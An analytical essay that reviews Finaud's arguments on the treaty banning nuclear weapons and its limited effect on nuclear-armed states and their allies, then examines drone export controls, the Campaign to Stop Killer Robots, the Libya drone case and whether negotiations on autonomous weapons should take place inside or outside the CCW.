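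The premise is in tension with the last part of Finaud's paper, which argues that nuclear use is becoming more likely. Finaud points to the threats exchanged by the United States and North Korea, to doctrines that allow a nuclear response to conventional or even cyber attacks, and to about 1,900 warheads ready for use within 15 minutes. Governments are also lowering the yield of warheads and turning to cruise missiles, which are harder to detect. Both changes are attempts to make nuclear weapons less clumsy. Finaud also lists precise non-nuclear missiles, the kind of weapon that Wilson welcomes, as a danger, because an enemy might mistake one for a nuclear missile and retaliate. Finaud concludes that the trends make use "more likely if not inevitable". "More likely" is reasonable, but nothing on the list supports "inevitable".

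### The dispute over a ban without the owners

Nuclear-armed governments object that they and their allies depend on these weapons for their security, so disarmament can only come step by step, as the security environment permits. NTI notes that opponents also consider the ban divisive and say it could undermine the NPT. These objections reflect a disagreement about what the NPT allows. According to Finaud, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states believe that the NPT gives them a right to possess the weapons indefinitely. Most other members believe that they gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of early disarmament, and that possession was only to be tolerated temporarily.

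Finaud sides with the majority. He argues that the new treaty carries out the NPT's requirement to negotiate in good faith, and that, as North Korea has shown, governments encourage proliferation when they call nuclear weapons essential for themselves but unacceptable for everyone else. He also answers the argument for a step-by-step approach by listing steps the nuclear-armed states could take at once, such as bringing the 1996 treaty against nuclear tests into force or banning the production of fissile material for weapons.

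His verdict that the gradual approach has been ineffective for fifty years is too harsh, though. By the editorial's figures, American and Russian arsenals fell from a Cold War peak of some 90,000 warheads (other estimates are nearer 70,000) to 14,000, partly through agreements between the two countries. But more recent events support him, because governments that insist on gradual steps have taken few. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. According to allAfrica, the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said this left those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. He also said the latest NPT review was the third in a row to end without consensus.

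In 2017 Finaud thought the nuclear-armed states, which were staying out of the treaty, were unlikely to shift dramatically. He expected the treaty to work indirectly, by eroding the weapons' legitimacy. He wrote that it would "certainly" affect the policies of countries that rely on an ally's nuclear protection, host its weapons or let them pass through. But his next sentence says that these countries will have to adjust their policies *if they want to join*, which leaves those that don't want to join free to continue as before. The 2018 paper acknowledges more directly that success in persuading the nuclear-armed states "remains to be demonstrated".

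More than half of the world's states had signed or joined the treaty by September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 other signatories. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea remain outside the treaty, as do the other NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, Democracy Now! reports. Support is broad even in Asia, which has five of the nine nuclear-armed states. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counts 33 of the region's 45 states as parties, signatories or other supporters.

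The protected allies are the best test of Finaud's prediction, and so far they have hardly changed their positions. *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, decided not to attend the treaty's first review conference. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) describes a debate in Japan about relaxing the country's long-standing principles to allow American nuclear weapons into its territory, which would move it further from the treaty. Australia is a partial exception, because the deputy speaker of its lower house was due to attend the conference as an observer.

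The conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, which is easier to reach when every voting state has already accepted the ban. The parties challenged what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", urged all other states to join and expressed alarm at the growing reliance on nuclear weapons and the modernisation of arsenals. The trends they described are hard to reconcile with Finaud's hope that possession would become harder to defend, although nobody can know how governments would have behaved without the treaty.

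The most telling criticism came from Libby Flatoff of the Arms Control Association, a friendly organisation. Flatoff told delegates that the treaty had reinforced the norm against nuclear weapons but had not put "adequate pressure" on the states that own them. Flatoff urged the parties to press the United States, Russia and China for a freeze on the size of their nuclear forces, new talks on reductions and a guarantee that a human stays involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of these steps are similar to those Finaud listed in 2017, and states outside the treaty would have to take them.

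## Autonomous weapons and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Finaud has written far less about autonomous weapons than about nuclear ones. The GCSP's list of his publications up to September 2024 has no title on the subject. The *Le Temps* article on Libya is by the journalist Simon Petite, and its inclusion in the list shows only that Petite interviewed or cited Finaud. Finaud's 2018 paper on the humanitarian approach does not discuss autonomous weapons. A 2020 paper he co-wrote on armed drones is more informative because it deals with a new weapon that armies want.

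### Finaud on armed drones

Orozobekova and Finaud (2020), in *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, write mainly about remotely piloted aircraft. They mention artificial intelligence only in passing, when describing the Songar, a Turkish drone with a machine gun or grenade launcher that can operate in swarms. They expect almost every country to own missile-firing drones eventually. They fear that cheap drones will make armed force seem trivial and tempt authoritarian governments to use it against unrest at home. Manufacturers and governments that want a return on their investment will also push exports to irresponsible buyers.

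They propose stricter export controls rather than a ban. They examine the Arms Trade Treaty, which is binding, and two voluntary arrangements among exporters, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They find that the main weakness of all three is limited membership. The United States, China and Israel dominated the market, yet the United States had withdrawn its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty and Israel had not ratified it. China joined in July 2020, too late for the main text, which still treats it as a non-member, so the paper records the change only in an endnote.

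Even among the treaty's members, the share filing the required annual report fell from 79% for 2015 to 60% for 2018. The treaty's secretariat has no mandate to check whether an exporter's figures match an importer's, so that job falls to other governments, researchers and civil society. Orozobekova and Finaud therefore see civil society as a monitor as well as an advocate of wider rules.

The missile regime has a different defect, which is that many dangerous drones fall below the threshold for its strictest category. That threshold, set in the 1980s, is the ability to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Limits on range and payload would be even less use against autonomous weapons, since neither indicates whether software or a person picks the target.

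Orozobekova and Finaud want to include the producers. They recommend bringing China into the export regimes, opening discussion of the missile rules to more states, and building on the 2016 declaration on drone exports by 53 states. This approach is almost the reverse of the Ottawa Process, in which willing governments went ahead without the others. Orozobekova and Finaud admit that the voluntary regimes cannot punish anyone and that they expected no leadership from the US administration at the time.

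The paper shows that Finaud, though he supports the nuclear ban, does not prescribe a ban for every weapon that endangers civilians. It does not show that he would oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, because export controls govern who may buy a weapon, while the dispute over autonomy is about whether a machine may choose whom to attack.

### What the campaign wants

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots came out of the same organisations as the earlier campaigns. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems*, Human Rights Watch began assembling the coalition after warnings from scientists and from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. The campaign was founded in New York in 2012, according to a Harvard Law School chronology (2022), a year after the landmine and cluster munition campaigns merged. It first aimed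 to get autonomous weapons onto the UN's disarmament agenda in Geneva and succeeded by 2014, which the consortium calls extraordinarily swift.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has been much slower to get a treaty than the landmine campaign, which needed about five years from its founding to the signing ceremony in Ottawa. Ten years after the newer campaign was founded, governments had not even begun negotiations.

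The campaign first called for a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons, to be agreed before armies use them widely. It later added rules for weapons that would remain legal. GRIP (2020), a Belgian peace research institute, describes a note in which the campaign set out the main elements of a treaty. The note combines the ban with positive obligations, or duties to act, so that people keep meaningful control over other systems. It does not define an autonomous weapon. GRIP defends the omission by noting that several past arms treaties left definitions to the final negotiation.

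That defence is only partly convincing. Negotiators in Oslo could postpone the exact wording because everyone knew roughly what a landmine was. With autonomous weapons, the definition determines whether a treaty covers only a few future machines or also the air defences that navies have used for decades. The campaign's emphasis on human control is a better answer, because negotiators can ask what the operator knows and can still stop, however the weapon is classified.

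In 2021 the ICRC proposed a similar combination. It asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target, where and for how long a system could operate, and the situations in which armies could use it. A human would also have to supervise the system and be able to intervene in time. These proposals give some practical content to "meaningful human control", a phrase that is vague on its own. For example, a commander could let a system defend a ship against missiles for an hour but not let it hunt vehicles in a town for a week.

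### The comparison with lasers and landmines

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2020 that the campaign's strategy was unlikely to work because campaigners had modelled it on earlier successes instead of fitting it to the weapon. To test this, they compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel landmines and blinding lasers, looking at the issue, the actors and the institution in which they negotiated.

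Campaigners often cite blinding lasers as a precedent for a preventive ban. In October 1995, before such weapons had spread, the CCW states adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. But the protocol is narrow, and armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, even if the beam happens to blind somebody.

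The same CCW review that produced this ban failed to produce one on landmines. Both negotiations followed the consensus rule, but armies had millions of mines and thought they needed them. This supports Rosert and Sauer's main point that a campaign's prospects depend heavily on the weapon it opposes.

Autonomous weapons are a harder issue than landmines or blinding lasers. People can easily picture a mine or imagine being blinded, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a gun or a missile battery without changing how it looks. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that regulation is difficult because diplomats need a new language for it and armies are reluctant to give up the military value.

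The actors also differ. The ICRC and Sweden pressed for the laser ban, and the United States dropped its opposition in time for the ban to be adopted. On landmines, Canada and its partners could proceed without the United States because so many of the governments that used mines were willing to sign. Austria, Brazil and Chile have likewise championed a treaty on autonomous weapons, proposing negotiations in the CCW in 2018. But the states most able to build these weapons include those most opposed to a treaty, and the nuclear ban faces the same difficulty.

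The CCW produced the ban on blinding lasers, but campaigners left it to get a ban on landmines. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also started in the CCW, although these weapons are closer to landmines than to blinding lasers in how much armies value them.

Rosert and Sauer advise the campaign to change its arguments, the kind of rule it seeks and its choice of institution. They would rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, since better software could weaken it, and more on the argument from human dignity that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They also prefer a rule requiring that weapons stay under human control over a ban on a category of objects.

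The advice about dignity is sound, but an argument that would hold even if machines killed fewer civilians is less likely to persuade a defence ministry. Governments acted on mines and cluster munitions in response to evidence of civilian casualties. The advice about the rule is close to what campaigners were already proposing, as GRIP's account of the treaty elements shows. By the end of 2020 the campaign was no longer asking only for a ban, so this part of the objection applies more to its name and slogans than to its proposals.

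### Military value and missing victims

Campaigners have no comparable answer on military value. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A drone that finds its own target needs no link in the final attack, and one operator can launch many at once. A 2026 report by France's Assemblée nationale presents the rise of autonomous weapons as a major technological and strategic break. Governments that share this view will not give the weapons up as readily as they gave up blinding lasers. A rule on human control would restrict them less than a ban, but it could still reduce speed, which is much of what they want from autonomy.

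The best-known possible case of people attacked by an autonomous weapon comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made drones against retreating troops the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data connection to an operator. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel called Turkey's advanced military technology "a decisive element" in the defeat of the opposing side in western Libya. That assessment covers the technology as a whole, so it doesn't show how much autonomy contributed.

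The case also does not establish that a machine chose to kill anyone. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* notes that the panel gave few technical details, and concludes that the drones were "probably not quite killer robots". They could probably recognise moving objects on video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but lacked other abilities that experts associate with full autonomy. Their operators had also programmed the mission, which is a form of human control.

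This problem of evidence would partly remain even if there were more victims. A surgeon can recognise a landmine injury and a deminer can identify a bomblet by its casing, but investigators may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program selected the target. The army that launched it has little reason to hand over the software records. Campaigners can still document who died and which model of drone struck them, but they will often depend on the attacker to learn how the target was selected, which matters most to their case.

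### Inside or outside the CCW

By 2021 most governments taking part in the CCW talks wanted a new binding instrument. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a minority considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, while other states had not taken a clear position. Because the talks required consensus, the minority could block a mandate to negotiate, and the review conference of 13 to 17 December 2021 ended without one. In *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, Bannenberg (2022) calls this a missed opportunity to secure meaningful human control.

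Human Rights Watch had already raised the possibility of negotiating outside the CCW, and *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued for it in full. It proposed either an independent process or negotiations under the General Assembly, the two routes that had led to the earlier treaties. When critics object that military powers would stay away, campaigners reply, as before, that stigma would also influence states outside the treaty.

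The case for leaving the CCW is strong, but the case for relying on stigma is weaker. Stigma works when others can catch a government using a weapon, and Libya shows how hard it is to establish that a weapon acted autonomously. A treaty without the main developers would therefore need good ways to check how its members keep weapons under control, if only to give countries outside it a standard to copy.

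Governments have kept both routes open. In 2023 the CCW parties told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. That December the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It adopted a second in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, which led to consultations in New York the next year. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both against. None opened treaty negotiations, but the votes show that a General Assembly process would start with a large majority.

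In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW's next review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, was too late to meet that deadline and could at most start negotiations. Dorian Burkhalter, a journalist at Swissinfo, wrote beforehand that it was unclear whether states would do so or accept any bans. Burkhalter thought that opening talks would send a strong signal after several countries withdrew from the landmine treaty. But the CCW still required consensus, and two of its most powerful members had voted against even the General Assembly's resolution a year earlier.
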